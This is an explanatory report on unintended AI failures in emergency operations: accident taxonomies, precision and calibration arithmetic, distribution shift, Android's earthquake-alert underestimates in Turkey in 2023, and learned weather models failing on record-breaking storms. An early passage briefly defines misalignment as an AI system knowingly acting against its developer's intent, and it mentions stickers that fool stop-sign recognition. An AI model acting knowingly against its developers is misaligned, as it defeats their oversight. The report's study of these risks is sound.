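# Unintended failures of AI systems in emergencies and other high-stakes field operations

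## What counts as an unintended failure, and how errors are measured

An unintended failure of an AI system is a wrong output or harmful recommendation that no attacker, user or designer tried to cause. These failures do the most damage when people act on the output quickly and cannot easily undo their actions, as in disaster response, emergency medicine, policing and war.

Most of the systems in question rely on machine learning. They apply statistical patterns that an algorithm has extracted from past examples, the training data, rather than rules written by a programmer. SAPEA, through which Europe's science academies advise the European Commission, reviewed the use of these systems in crises at the request of the Commission's emergency response centre. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (SAPEA, 2025) covers uses including flood and wildfire forecasting, the detection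 of damaged buildings in satellite and drone images, emergency call handling, evacuation routing, the allocation of relief supplies and chatbots for the public. SAPEA judges that the systems perform best for hazards that recur often in similar settings.

### Failures without an adversary

One way to distinguish unintended failures from other AI risks is by who, if anyone, meant harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), sorts risks this way. In misuse, a user instructs the system to do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. In a mistake, no one instructs the system to do harm, and it causes harm without knowing that it will. The paper gives the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line by overloading it, because it has no information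 that the line needs maintenance. A fourth category, structural risks, covers harms that arise among many people, organisations and systems and that no single party could have prevented.

Shah and colleagues then set mistakes aside because, they argue, testing and other ordinary safety engineering should prevent mistakes from causing severe harm. But they define severe harm as harm to humanity as a whole. Rescuers never visiting a collapsed house is far less severe than that, so this reasoning does not apply to field operations. They do suggest more capable systems, staged deployment, "shields" that check an action before it takes effect, and avoiding situations with extreme stakes. Emergency services will find the last of these hard to follow because they routinely work in high-stakes situations.

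Intent distinguishes an attack from an accident, but the same technical weakness can underlie both. Researchers have made computer vision systems ignore stop signs by putting a few small stickers on the signs. Glare or a broken sensor can corrupt an input just as thoroughly without anyone intending it.

### Three kinds of accident

*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, divides AI accidents into failures of robustness, specification and assurance. This is the best-known division, and Arnold and Toner credit it to Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and the safety team at DeepMind. They illustrate each kind of failure with invented scenarios, most of which they modelled on real incidents.

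A robustness failure occurs when abnormal or unexpected inputs make a system malfunction. In one scenario, a chemical plant relies on a model that reads sensor data and indicates when the exhaust vents can safely be left open. A windstorm disrupts several sensors, but the model's output stays at "safe", so the operators leave the vents open. An unscheduled production run then sends chlorine gas towards the city.

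In a failure of specification, the system follows its instructions, but the instructions omit something important. For example, a truck overturns on a freeway during a wildfire, and navigation apps redirect drivers to side roads with little traffic. Those roads are empty because the authorities have evacuated the neighbourhood, and the fire then traps the cars. The routing algorithm has found the quickest way round, which is all its designers specified.

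Assurance fails when people cannot adequately monitor or control a running system. Arnold and Toner imagine software that directs New York's ambulances to hospitals with free beds. On New Year's Day it starts to send calls from all over the city to a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers notice but do nothing, because the software's earlier odd decisions had turned out well. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated outputs and too little on information that contradicts them. The report cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when correction took extra effort. Automation bias also leads people to overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag, as happens in aviation and monitoring tasks.

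The categories overlap, since the ambulance software malfunctions first and the dispatchers then fail to stop it. They are still useful for identifying different remedies, because better sensors would not have helped the drivers in the wildfire. They also help explain why testing alone has limits. Engineers can validate an aircraft's control system and guarantee a very low chance of failure, but CSET notes that they cannot give a comparable guarantee for machine learning. Developers often check a small sample of decisions by hand. Arnold and Toner point out that this may show that a system behaves acceptably on average but give no confidence about extreme cases, which are the ones emergency services exist to handle.

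In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, published by the same centre four years later, Hoffmann (2025) uses the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,200 real incidents and near misses, to identify six routes to harm. Three are intentional: harm by design, misuse and attacks. The unintentional ones are AI failures (errors, malfunctions, bias), failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a working system causes harm because of the setting in which people use it.

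Hoffmann's failures of human oversight correspond fairly closely to Arnold and Toner's assurance failures, and Hoffmann's AI failures include most robustness problems. Integration harm has no close equivalent in Arnold and Toner's older scheme, though the wildfire scenario would fit it. Hoffmann's example is ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunfire by sound. In Chicago it generated about 70 police dispatches a day, and officers then took longer to reach the scenes of emergency calls than before. The delay would have occurred even if every detection had been correct, so an evaluation of the detector alone would have missed it.

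In a random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann linked 89 to AI failures, more than to any other mechanism. That figure is less representative of AI incidents in general than of the database, because the entries depend on journalism, which favours striking events, and because Hoffmann treated borderline cases as unintentional unless there was evidence to the contrary. Hoffmann describes intent as a spectrum, with a good deal of negligence and recklessness in the middle.

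Hoffmann classifies military targeting systems as harm by design, because their developers and users both intend harm, but grants that these systems can also fail and cause harm that nobody intended. In this report, a strike on the wrong building is an unintended failure, even if the system is designed to help destroy buildings.

### Why field operations are hard for learned systems

A learned system works best when a new case resembles thousands of earlier ones, and disasters seldom do. SAPEA observes that extreme events are rare by definition, so training data include few of them, and that the patterns shift as the climate changes and people alter the land. A flood model that works in one river basin may also fail in the next, where the hydrology, sensors and historical records are different.

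Data also get worse just when they are needed. *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice* (Utkar, 2026) describes uneven rain-gauge coverage in Bangladesh, cloud and smoke that obscured wildfires in Australia, and reports of displaced people that arrived late or incomplete from conflict zones. It also reports that in several deployments the areas with the weakest data were among the most vulnerable, and that the models sometimes gave them lower risk scores than conditions on the ground warranted because they counted missing reports as an absence of need. Utkar writes for Omdena, a company that builds such tools, which gives these admissions some weight.

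Even complete data may measure the wrong thing. SAPEA notes that a satellite image can show the extent of a flood but not how many people the flood has cut off from safe drinking water.

Scoring a system requires ground truth, the best available record of what was really the case. In the field, that record tends to become available only after the decision. Inspectors, for example, reach a damaged street days later. In Utkar's account, fire crews came to trust a detection system only after comparing its outputs with their own observations over several seasons. For some questions, no agreed record exists. SAPEA cites a study that used two methods to rank the communes of Burkina Faso by social vulnerability from the same datasets. Many of the communes ranked most vulnerable by one method were ranked least vulnerable by the other, and no later event will show which ranking was correct.

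These problems get worse when there is less time to check a decision, and that time can range from hours to seconds. Arnold and Toner warn that when software acts faster than a person can, the harm may be complete before any operator knows that something has gone wrong.

### Measuring errors: a thousand buildings

Suppose a storm damages 100 of a town's 1,000 buildings. A system uses aerial photographs to estimate the probability that each building is damaged, and inspectors later visit every building. The results fall into four groups.

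| Probability given by the system | Buildings | Damaged | Intact | Share damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| 60% | 80 | 32 | 48 | 40% |
| 20% | 160 | 16 | 144 | 10% |
| 2% | 700 | 7 | 693 | 1% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10% |

The base rate is how common the event is among everything the system examines, here 100 damaged buildings in 1,000, or 10%. Somebody must choose a threshold, the probability above which the system raises an alert. At a threshold of 50%, the system flags 140 buildings, of which 77 are damaged.

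Sensitivity is the share of real events that the system detects. Here it detected 77 of the 100 damaged buildings, or 77%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, which here is 77 of 140, or 55%. Sensitivity matters to a family in one of the 23 damaged buildings that the system missed, while precision matters to a rescue team that drives to 63 intact houses.

Moving the threshold on the same model trades precision against sensitivity. At 80%, the system flags only 60 buildings; precision rises to 75% and sensitivity drops to 45%. At 10%, it flags 300 and catches 93 of the 100 damaged ones, but precision falls to 31%. Precision also depends on the base rate. When the event is rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the alerts from an otherwise unchanged detector.

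Plain accuracy, the share of all buildings that the system classifies correctly, is a poor guide here. A system that never flagged anything would be right about the 900 intact buildings and score 90%. With the 10% threshold, the system finds nearly all the damage but scores 78.6%.

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let *C* be the loss from a wasted visit and *L* the loss from leaving a damaged building unvisited. If a building has probability *p* of damage, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C* from visiting it and *pL* from staying away. A visit is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). If missing a damaged building is six times as bad as a wasted visit, the threshold should be one in seven, or about 14%.

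That rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and this one is poorly calibrated. Inspectors found damage in 75% of the buildings it marked at 90%. An official who added up all its probabilities would expect 148 damaged buildings and find 100. The error also leads to bad decisions. The system marks the third group at 20%, which is above the 14% threshold, so the team visits all 160 buildings. Only 10% of them are damaged, so the team makes 144 wasted visits to avoid 16 misses. If each miss is as bad as six wasted visits, those 16 misses are equivalent to only 96 wasted visits.

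### When the data change

All these figures come from one town after one storm. They apply elsewhere only to the extent that the data there are similar. A difference between the data a system was built on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, describes it as common in real-world use.

The input, such as a photograph, is *x*, and the outcome, such as damage, is *y*. Training gives the system an estimate of P(*y*|*x*), the probability of each outcome given the input, from examples whose inputs follow a distribution P(*x*).

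Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of inputs, P(*x*), changes but the relation between inputs and outcome, P(*y*|*x*), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Another example is a damage model trained on concrete apartment blocks and then given photographs of timber houses. Each picture still has a correct answer, and a person might see it at once, but the model was not trained on pictures of that kind.

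In concept shift, the relation between input and outcome changes, so the same input now goes with a different outcome. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives the example of a traffic signal, where the same vehicle counts in each lane can be followed by quite different traffic over the next few minutes once the wider flow has changed. Similarly, an intact roof seen from above usually means a sound house after a windstorm, but after a flood the ground floor may be ruined.

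The distinction affects how soon an operator can detect the problem. An operator can look for unfamiliar inputs before outcomes are known by comparing incoming photographs with the training set. If the relation between photographs and outcomes has changed, the photographs may still look ordinary, and the operator can detect the change only by checking against ground truth, which arrives late.

The base rate can also shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) treats this separately as prior probability shift, in which damaged buildings look the same but are more or less common. A system calibrated in a badly hit town will overstate the damage in a lightly hit one.

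SAPEA reports that current models can struggle to lower their stated confidence when the data change, and that they tend to be overconfident in wrong outputs, particularly under distribution shift. Users may therefore get no warning that an output is unreliable. This also limits abstention, in which a system declines to answer and passes the case to a person, because a system that abstains when its confidence is low will not pass on the errors it is confident about.

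## Android earthquake alerts in Turkey, February 2023

On 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-eastern Turkey, and one of magnitude 7.5 followed later that day. More than 55,000 people died. Google's Android Earthquake Alerts system, which uses ordinary phones as sensors, detected both earthquakes but badly underestimated their size, so it sent its most urgent warning to almost nobody.

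### How shaking becomes an alert

An earthquake sends out fast P-waves, which do little damage, and S-waves, which travel at roughly half the speed and cause most of the shaking. An early-warning system detects the first waves near the source and alerts people the S-waves have not yet reached. National systems in countries such as Japan and Mexico use dedicated seismometers. Google's system uses the accelerometers in Android phones, the sensors that detect when a phone is turned sideways.

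Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, nearly all of whom work for Google, describe the detection process in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (2026). A phone takes part only while it is plugged in and lying still. Its software checks for sudden changes in acceleration like those a P-wave or S-wave produces. When it detects one, the phone sends its acceleration record and approximate location to Google's servers.

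The servers then search for an earthquake that would explain the pattern of signals from many phones. If one fits well enough, the system declares an earthquake. Marc Stogaitis, an engineer at Google, explains in Dumé (2025), *Android phone network makes an effective early warning system for earthquakes*, that the system uses the arrival times and amplitudes of the waves to estimate the earthquake's size and when and where the rupture began. It updates these estimates about once a second as more data arrive.

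An earthquake's magnitude describes its overall size, while intensity is the strength of shaking at a particular place, measured on the Modified Mercalli Intensity (MMI) scale. The system calculates the expected intensity around the source and, if the estimated magnitude is above 4.5, sends two kinds of alert. People in areas with an expected MMI of 3 or 4 (weak or light shaking) get a "BeAware" alert, an ordinary notification that Do Not Disturb silences. People in areas with an expected MMI of 5 or more get a "TakeAction" alert, which fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm even on a silenced phone.

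Mousavi and colleagues published the system's log for a magnitude 6.2 earthquake that struck off Marmara Ereğlisi, west of Istanbul, in April 2025. The log shows how much the alerts depend on the magnitude estimate.

| Seconds after the earthquake began | Estimated magnitude | Reach of BeAware alerts | Reach of TakeAction alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 4.83 | 70 km | 0 km |
| 8.9 | 5.03 | 92 km | 10 km |
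| 10.9 | 5.58 | 234 km | 14 km |
| 12.7 | 5.82 | 329 km | 28 km |
| 17.1 | 6.04 | 365 km | 29 km |

Google set the fixed thresholds used in this process. Galderic Lastras, a geologist at the University of Barcelona, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *Android earthquake early warning system proves effective on smartphones* that civil protection authorities have no part in deciding whether to send an alert. Officials also could not approve each alert, because the waves arrive within seconds.

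The detection software consists mainly of handwritten rules. The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed* reports that the system still relies on classic signal processing, to which Google is now adding AI forecasting models. MyShake, a research network described in *Towards Global Earthquake Early Warning with the MyShake Smartphone Seismic Network* (2019), uses a neural network on each phone to recognise earthquakes. The failure in Turkey was therefore probably not a failure of machine learning in the narrow sense. But engineers also tune handwritten rules on records of past earthquakes, and very large earthquakes are as scarce in those records as in any training set.

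### The two underestimates

The first earthquake struck at 04:17. According to Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes*, which summarises Google's later analysis, the system estimated the magnitude at 4.5 after 7.1 seconds and never raised the estimate above 4.9. About half a million devices within 64 km received BeAware alerts. The BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that the system sent only 469 TakeAction alerts. With an accurate estimate, it could have sent TakeAction alerts to ten million people within 98 miles (158 km) of the epicentre, giving them up to 35 seconds of warning. Many of them were asleep, and only a TakeAction alert would have woken them.

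Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so an error of 2.9 units is much larger than it looks. The energy *E* that an earthquake of magnitude *M* radiates follows approximately

log₁₀ *E* = 1.5*M* + constant,

so each unit of magnitude multiplies the energy by 10^1.5, or about 32. The difference between 4.9 and 7.8 corresponds to a factor of 10^(1.5 × 2.9) = 10^4.35, or about 22,000.

The system did better on the second earthquake. It first estimated the magnitude at 6.1 and then at 6.3, but the true value was 7.5, so the second estimate understated the energy released by a factor of about 63. Just under four million phones received BeAware alerts, with warning times from seconds to more than a minute, but only 8,158 received TakeAction alerts.

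The thresholds made these errors worse. In the 2025 log, a magnitude estimate of 4.83 produced no TakeAction area, which is consistent with a maximum estimate of 4.9 producing hardly any in 2023. The system had detected an earthquake near millions of people, but a phone on a bedside table gave either a quiet notification or nothing. The rule that Mousavi and colleagues describe uses a single best estimate of magnitude, with no stated margin for the chance that the true value is much higher. Such a margin would warn more people in large earthquakes, but it would also cause false alarms in small ones, which are far more common.

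### Why the first seconds reveal so little

An earthquake grows as its rupture spreads from one point along the fault, which can take a minute or more in the largest earthquakes. The final magnitude is hard to estimate until the rupture is complete, according to Mostafa Mousavi, the Harvard seismologist who led the 2025 evaluation and also works for Google (Simon, 2026, *The smartphone system that detected seismic activity and saved lives in Venezuela*). After five seconds, an earthquake that will reach magnitude 7.8 may have broken only a small part of the fault, and its waves can resemble those of a much smaller earthquake.

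Amplitude is also an unreliable guide to magnitude. The MyShake researchers point out that earthquakes of the same magnitude produce widely varying ground motion at the same distance. Elisa Buforn and Maurizio Mattesini, geophysicists at the Complutense University of Madrid, told Science Media Centre Spain that early-warning systems in general have a known weakness with earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 and above, because many of these earthquakes consist of several ruptures in succession. Waiting for more data improves the estimate but shortens the warning time. Strong shaking spreads at 3 to 3.5 km a second, so it travels another 30 to 35 km during a ten-second delay.

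This explains a low first estimate, but not why the estimate stayed at 4.9 while the rupture continued to grow. Google attributed that to three faults in its system. The software used only ten seconds of data to estimate an earthquake's properties. It included noisy phones, some of which triggered late. The BeAware alerts, which were the system's first, mild warnings, also made phones vibrate, and this disturbed the accelerometers and degraded the data the system needed to issue stronger warnings.

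### The repair and the replay

Google extended the 10-second window to 30 seconds, became more selective about which phones to include, and stopped BeAware alerts from making phones vibrate. Its researchers then replayed the first earthquake with the new software. In this replay, the system estimated a magnitude of 4.6 after 6.3 seconds and 7.4 after 24 seconds. It generated 10 million TakeAction alerts, with up to 35 seconds of warning, and 67 million BeAware alerts.

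The first magnitude estimate barely changed, from 4.5 to 4.6, so the improvement came from letting the estimate rise afterward. This helps people farther away most, because strong shaking travels 72 to 84 km in 24 seconds. Anyone closer would have had to rely on TakeAction alerts based on earlier, lower estimates, and those alerts cover a smaller area.

Such a replay can show that the faults Google found contributed to the failure and that the new software would handle the same data much better. It is weak evidence of how the software would perform in the next large earthquake, because the engineers already knew how large this one was and chose their changes after studying what went wrong. Many changes could have raised the estimate for this earthquake, and some of them would work badly on another. The replay also cannot show whether the new settings overestimate small earthquakes. Testing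 that requires running the software on thousands of ordinary ones.

Replaying old recordings also leaves out the effect of alerts on how people handle their phones. The recordings come from a night when about half a million phones received an alert. Had 77 million alerts gone out, many people would have picked up their phones while the system was still measuring. Something like this may have happened after the 2025 earthquake. An aftershock followed within about two minutes, and seismological agencies put its magnitude at between 4.7 and 5.9. Google's system estimated 4.13, below the alert threshold, and sent no alert. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that people handling their phones after the first alert contributed to the low estimate, along with lingering waves from the main shock.

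It would be more convincing to test the system on whole disasters that engineers did not use to build or repair it, which is called a held-out event test. Researchers can do this for a weather model by withholding the strongest storms from its training data, but few very large earthquakes have struck where there were many phones to record them. The Myanmar earthquake of March 2025 was an obvious candidate. The BBC asked Google how the system had performed there but had received no answer when it published its report in July 2025.

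Outside scientists cannot easily test the system themselves because, according to TechSpot, its algorithms are proprietary and privacy concerns restrict access to user data. Allen Husker, a seismologist at the California Institute of Technology, called the system "very impressive" and said that independent access to the algorithms and data would help build confidence in it.

### The delay in disclosure

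The BBC spent months in 2023 looking for people in the earthquake zone who had received a TakeAction alert before the first earthquake, initially hoping to report on a success. 9to5Google's *Android's earthquake warnings failed during devastating Turkey quake in February* (2023) says that reporters interviewed hundreds of people, none of whom recalled a warning. Google told the BBC that the system had "performed well". In a statement printed in Android Authority's *Android's earthquake alerts may have failed in Turkey* (2023), Google said that the system had detected both major earthquakes. This was true, but the statement left out the magnitude estimates and the number of people who got the urgent alert.

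Google's researchers published those details in *Science* in July 2025, almost two and a half years after the earthquakes. Google told the BBC that every early-warning system struggles to tune its algorithms for large events, that it continues to improve its own after each earthquake, and that the service supplements national systems rather than replacing them. The first point is fair, as the Madrid geophysicists' comments show, but it does not explain the delay in publication.

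Elizabeth Reddy of the Colorado School of Mines told the BBC, "I'm really frustrated that it took so long." Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, worried that some countries might decide not to build a warning system because Google already provided one. Google's delay in explaining the failure made that decision harder to get right. Its alerts covered 98 countries by the end of 2023, and for another year and a half their governments had press reports of the failure but no explanation from Google. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025), Google's announcement of the *Science* paper, describes successful alerts in the Philippines, Nepal and Turkey but not the 2023 failure.

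### The wider record

The failure in Turkey is one event in a large and mostly good record. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025, in *Science*) reports that over three years the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month and sent alerts for about 60 of them, roughly 18 million alerts a month. Mainly because of this system, the number of people with access to earthquake warnings rose from 250 million in 2019 to 2.5 billion. *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system* (Timmer, 2025) counts only three false alerts in roughly 1,300 events, two caused by thunderstorms and one by a mass of vibrating phones.

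In a more conspicuous false alarm on 14 February 2025, people in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro received two alerts for earthquakes off the Brazilian coast. Seismological networks had recorded nothing there, according to Agência Brasil's *National Observatory sees no sign of earthquake announced by Google* (2025). Google apologised and switched the system off in Brazil, as Android Central's *Google shuts down its earthquake alerts in Brazil after a warning failure* reports.

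Averages over thousands of earthquakes are a poor measure of how the system performs in rare large ones. Stogaitis reports that the median error of the first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 in three years. This is a real improvement for typical earthquakes, but the median would hardly change if the system misjudged every earthquake above magnitude 7.5. User surveys have a similar gap because only people who received an alert could respond. Of more than 1.5 million respondents worldwide, 85% called their alert very helpful, but the survey could not include the millions in Turkey who got none.

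The system detected the 2025 Marmara Ereğlisi earthquake in 5.3 seconds and alerted more than 16 million users. Mousavi and colleagues report 99% precision and 90% sensitivity, measured by the population of the areas that the alerts covered in time. The median warning time was 56 seconds.

Those figures are for BeAware alerts. About eight million people experienced shaking of MMI 5 or more, the level that calls for a TakeAction alert, but the system failed to send one to 99% of them. The remaining 1%, about 117,000 people, lived in areas where the alert arrived 7 to 18 seconds after the shaking. Most of the eight million had already received a BeAware notification, and they were awake to see it because the earthquake struck just before one in the afternoon. Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that these notifications would mostly not have woken people at night, and that emphasising them "obscures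 critical performance gaps".

They attribute the missed alerts to an underestimate of magnitude, 6.04 instead of 6.2, but an overestimate of depth recorded in their log also appears to have contributed. When the magnitude estimate peaked, the system placed the source 32 km deep, about two to three times the true depth. Seven seconds later it had revised the depth to 12 km, and the calculated TakeAction area extended to 37 km even though the magnitude estimate had fallen. Istanbul, where buildings experienced MMI 5 shaking, is 75 km from the epicentre, so even the larger area would not have included it.

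Precision cannot be used to detect this kind of failure because it is calculated only from the alerts that a system sends. In February 2023 the ground certainly shook everywhere within 64 km of the epicentre, so few of the half million BeAware alerts would have been false.

Marmara Ereğlisi was also a relatively easy case. Mousavi and colleagues call magnitude 6.2 a "sweet spot" for early warning, large enough for widespread alerts but below the range where magnitude estimates tend to stall. The system faced a harder test in Venezuela on 24 June 2026, when earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck 39 seconds apart. The Next Web's *Google earthquake alerts warned 11.4M before Venezuela's quakes* (2026) reports that the system treated the overlapping waves as one large event and expanded the alert area as the estimate grew. By then Google had added an intermediate alert level. The system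 sent 11.4 million alerts, of which nearly 1.4 million were TakeAction, compared with 469 TakeAction alerts in the first Turkish earthquake.

This is better evidence for the repair than the replay is, because the engineers could not have adjusted the software to fit an earthquake that had not yet happened. But the total of 1.4 million alerts sent does not show how many people in the strongly shaken areas received one too late or not at all. More than 2,000 people died. Simon writes that the alerts saved perhaps several hundred people, without saying where the number comes from, while The Next Web judged it too soon to know whether they had saved anyone. In Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives*, Mousavi cites hundreds of videos and thousands of grateful comments as some of the strongest evidence that the system worked. Some of the videos show an alert 20 or 30 seconds before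 the shaking, which is good evidence that those people had time to act, but people who received no alert had no such video to post.

In October 2026 Google extended the alerts from 98 countries and regions to more than 200, as Kerns (2026) reports in *Android's Earthquake Alerts System is getting smarter*.

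## Learned weather models and storms stronger than any in their training data

Google's magnitude estimate for the first Turkish earthquake stopped rising far below the true value. Weather models that learn from past observations can similarly underestimate a storm stronger than any in their training data. Researchers have tested this directly by retraining a weather model on altered data.

### Two ways to forecast a storm

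A numerical weather model starts from the current state of the atmosphere and solves the physical equations that govern it, step by step, on a supercomputer. A learned model starts from the same state but predicts the next one from relationships in decades of past weather, as the National Weather Service explains in *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. Most learned models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). If *x*(*t*) is the state of the atmosphere at time *t*, training adjusts the parameters *θ* of a neural network *M* until

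*x*(*t* + 6 hours) ≈ *M*(*x*(*t*), *θ*)

holds as closely as possible across the historical record. To forecast several days ahead, the software feeds each output back in as the next input. A trained model runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a leading numerical one.

The physical equations hold for a storm of any strength, although numerical models have to approximate processes smaller than their grid cells. The training examples constrain the learned model *M* only for states similar to those in the record, so forecasting a state outside that range requires extrapolation.

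Extrapolation matters for evacuations because officials often have to decide before a storm reaches its peak. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues coastal watches about 48 hours before it expects dangerous winds and warnings about 36 hours before (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*). The winds of Hurricane Lee in 2023 increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. A storm that strengthens this quickly may still look moderate 36 hours from the coast, and if the forecast of its peak is too low, people who should leave may stay.

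### The removed-storm experiment

Meteorologists use the term "gray swan" for a weather event that is physically possible but so rare that the historical record contains no example. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created artificial gray swans by training FourCastNet, a publicly available learned model, from scratch on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 with different storms removed.

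The researchers measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which falls as the storm strengthens. For one training set, they removed every sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the top three levels of the hurricane scale. Two more sets each left out such storms in only one ocean basin. For a control set, they removed a quarter of the samples at random but kept all the strong storms. They trained five models on each set from different random starting points, 25 in all.

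The test used 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, which is roughly Category 5 in ERA5. For each storm, each version produced 255 forecasts, using five models, each run from 51 slightly different starting conditions.

| Version | Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, somewhat too weak |
| Rand | A random quarter, but no strong storms | About the same as Full |
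| noTC | Strong storms everywhere in the tropics | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| noWP | Strong storms in the western Pacific | All storms there intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |
| noNA | Strong storms in the North Atlantic | All storms there intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |

Almost all the Full and Rand forecasts for Hurricane Lee went below 970 hPa, but about a day late. Every noTC forecast had the storm weakening at first and then strengthening very slowly, with the pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. The output described a moderate Category 3 hurricane, and nothing in it indicated an error.

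The same thing happened across all 20 storms. When a forecast began while the storm was still weak, noTC had some skill for the first day, but its predicted intensification slowed sharply as the real storm approached 988 hPa. When a forecast began after the storm had passed that level, noTC predicted that it would weaken back towards the range in the training data. A few noTC runs reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

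The noTC version lacked examples of a strong storm becoming stronger. The Rand version rules out the smaller training set as the cause of the difference. Smoothing, a known tendency of learned models to blur sharp peaks, cannot explain it either, because all the versions shared one design and training method.

Sun and colleagues tested one kind of extreme weather and one model, an early one that took little enough compute to train 25 times. They conjecture that other learned models have the same limitation, because those models are trained in much the same way. The versions in use were trained on data that includes many Category 5 storms. For them, a gray swan would be a storm stronger than all of those, and no observations of such a storm exist to test them on.

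### Why storms in another ocean helped

The noTC training data still included pressures below 988 hPa, from large winter storms in the middle latitudes. These examples did not help the network learn how a tropical cyclone deepens, because the two kinds of storm work differently. A tropical cyclone draws its energy from the heat released by condensing water vapour, and its strongest winds blow close to the centre. A mid-latitude storm draws its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air masses, and often has very low pressure with only light winds.

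Cyclones in the Atlantic and the western Pacific share the same physics. The noNA models' training data included many tropical cyclones that deepened to Category 5, though none in the Atlantic, so the models had to apply a process they had learned elsewhere. The noTC models would have had to forecast such deepening without any examples of it. Sun and colleagues found the transfer between oceans surprising, because the inputs implicitly encode location and the network could have tied what it learned to one ocean.

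Transfer between regions was only partial, as the noWP version matched Full on just 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms. This may be because removing that region's strong storms took out about half of all the strong-storm samples. *Tianmu-TC* (2026) gives some support for transfer using a different design. Its model trained only on western Pacific cyclones and still forecast storms in five other basins. Similar transfer may explain why the learned model GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well. Pedram Hassanzadeh, who co-led the removed-storm study, told Smart Cities Dive (2026) that the models can forecast an event with no precedent in one region if it "occurred once in a while in another region".

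Whether a storm requires a model to extrapolate depends on the storms from every region in its training data, so a town's worst storm on record may be well within the model's range.

### How a model can lead on average and fail on the record

On the usual measures of global and tropical forecast accuracy, Full, Rand and noTC scored about the same. They also did equally well on weaker cyclones and on the tracks of strong ones, since the broad background winds that steer a storm are not rare. An agency choosing among the three on standard scores would have had no reason to reject noTC.

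Simple arithmetic explains why. Cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations, a figure that Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) cite in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*. Suppose one model has an average squared error of 1 everywhere, while another has an error of 0.9 outside cyclones and *b* inside them. The second model has the better global score whenever

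0.995 × 0.9 + 0.005*b* < 1,

that is, whenever *b* is less than 20.9. Its squared errors inside cyclones could be twenty times as large as the first model's and it would still lead the ranking.

Even averages taken only over cyclones can hide failures. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reassessed the learned model Pangu-Weather on cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024. The model beat numerical models overall but did worse than them on the rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

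### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested learned models on real record-breaking weather in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026, first posted in 2025), whereas the removed-storm experiment had to create its gray swans. They compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical model. They counted a record whenever a value went beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for that grid cell and calendar month. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land, though neighbouring cells often counted the same event.

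The learned models mostly beat HRES on 2020 weather overall, but for record-breaking events HRES beat all of them at nearly every lead time, and by the widest margin in forecasts only a few days ahead. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their error grew almost in proportion to how far the event went beyond the previous record. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an implicit soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. The results for 2018 were similar.

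Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that much of this gap comes from how the models are compared. Each of the three learned models gives a single forecast and is trained to minimize squared error. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a record 42°C tomorrow and a 90% chance of 36°C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean, 36.6°C, so a model trained this way will miss the record even if it has learned the odds perfectly. HRES instead computes one possible course of the weather, which may include the record. A forecast pulled toward the mean would also fall further short the more extreme the outcome, so the growing error that Zhang and colleagues found does not by itself prove that the models cannot extrapolate.

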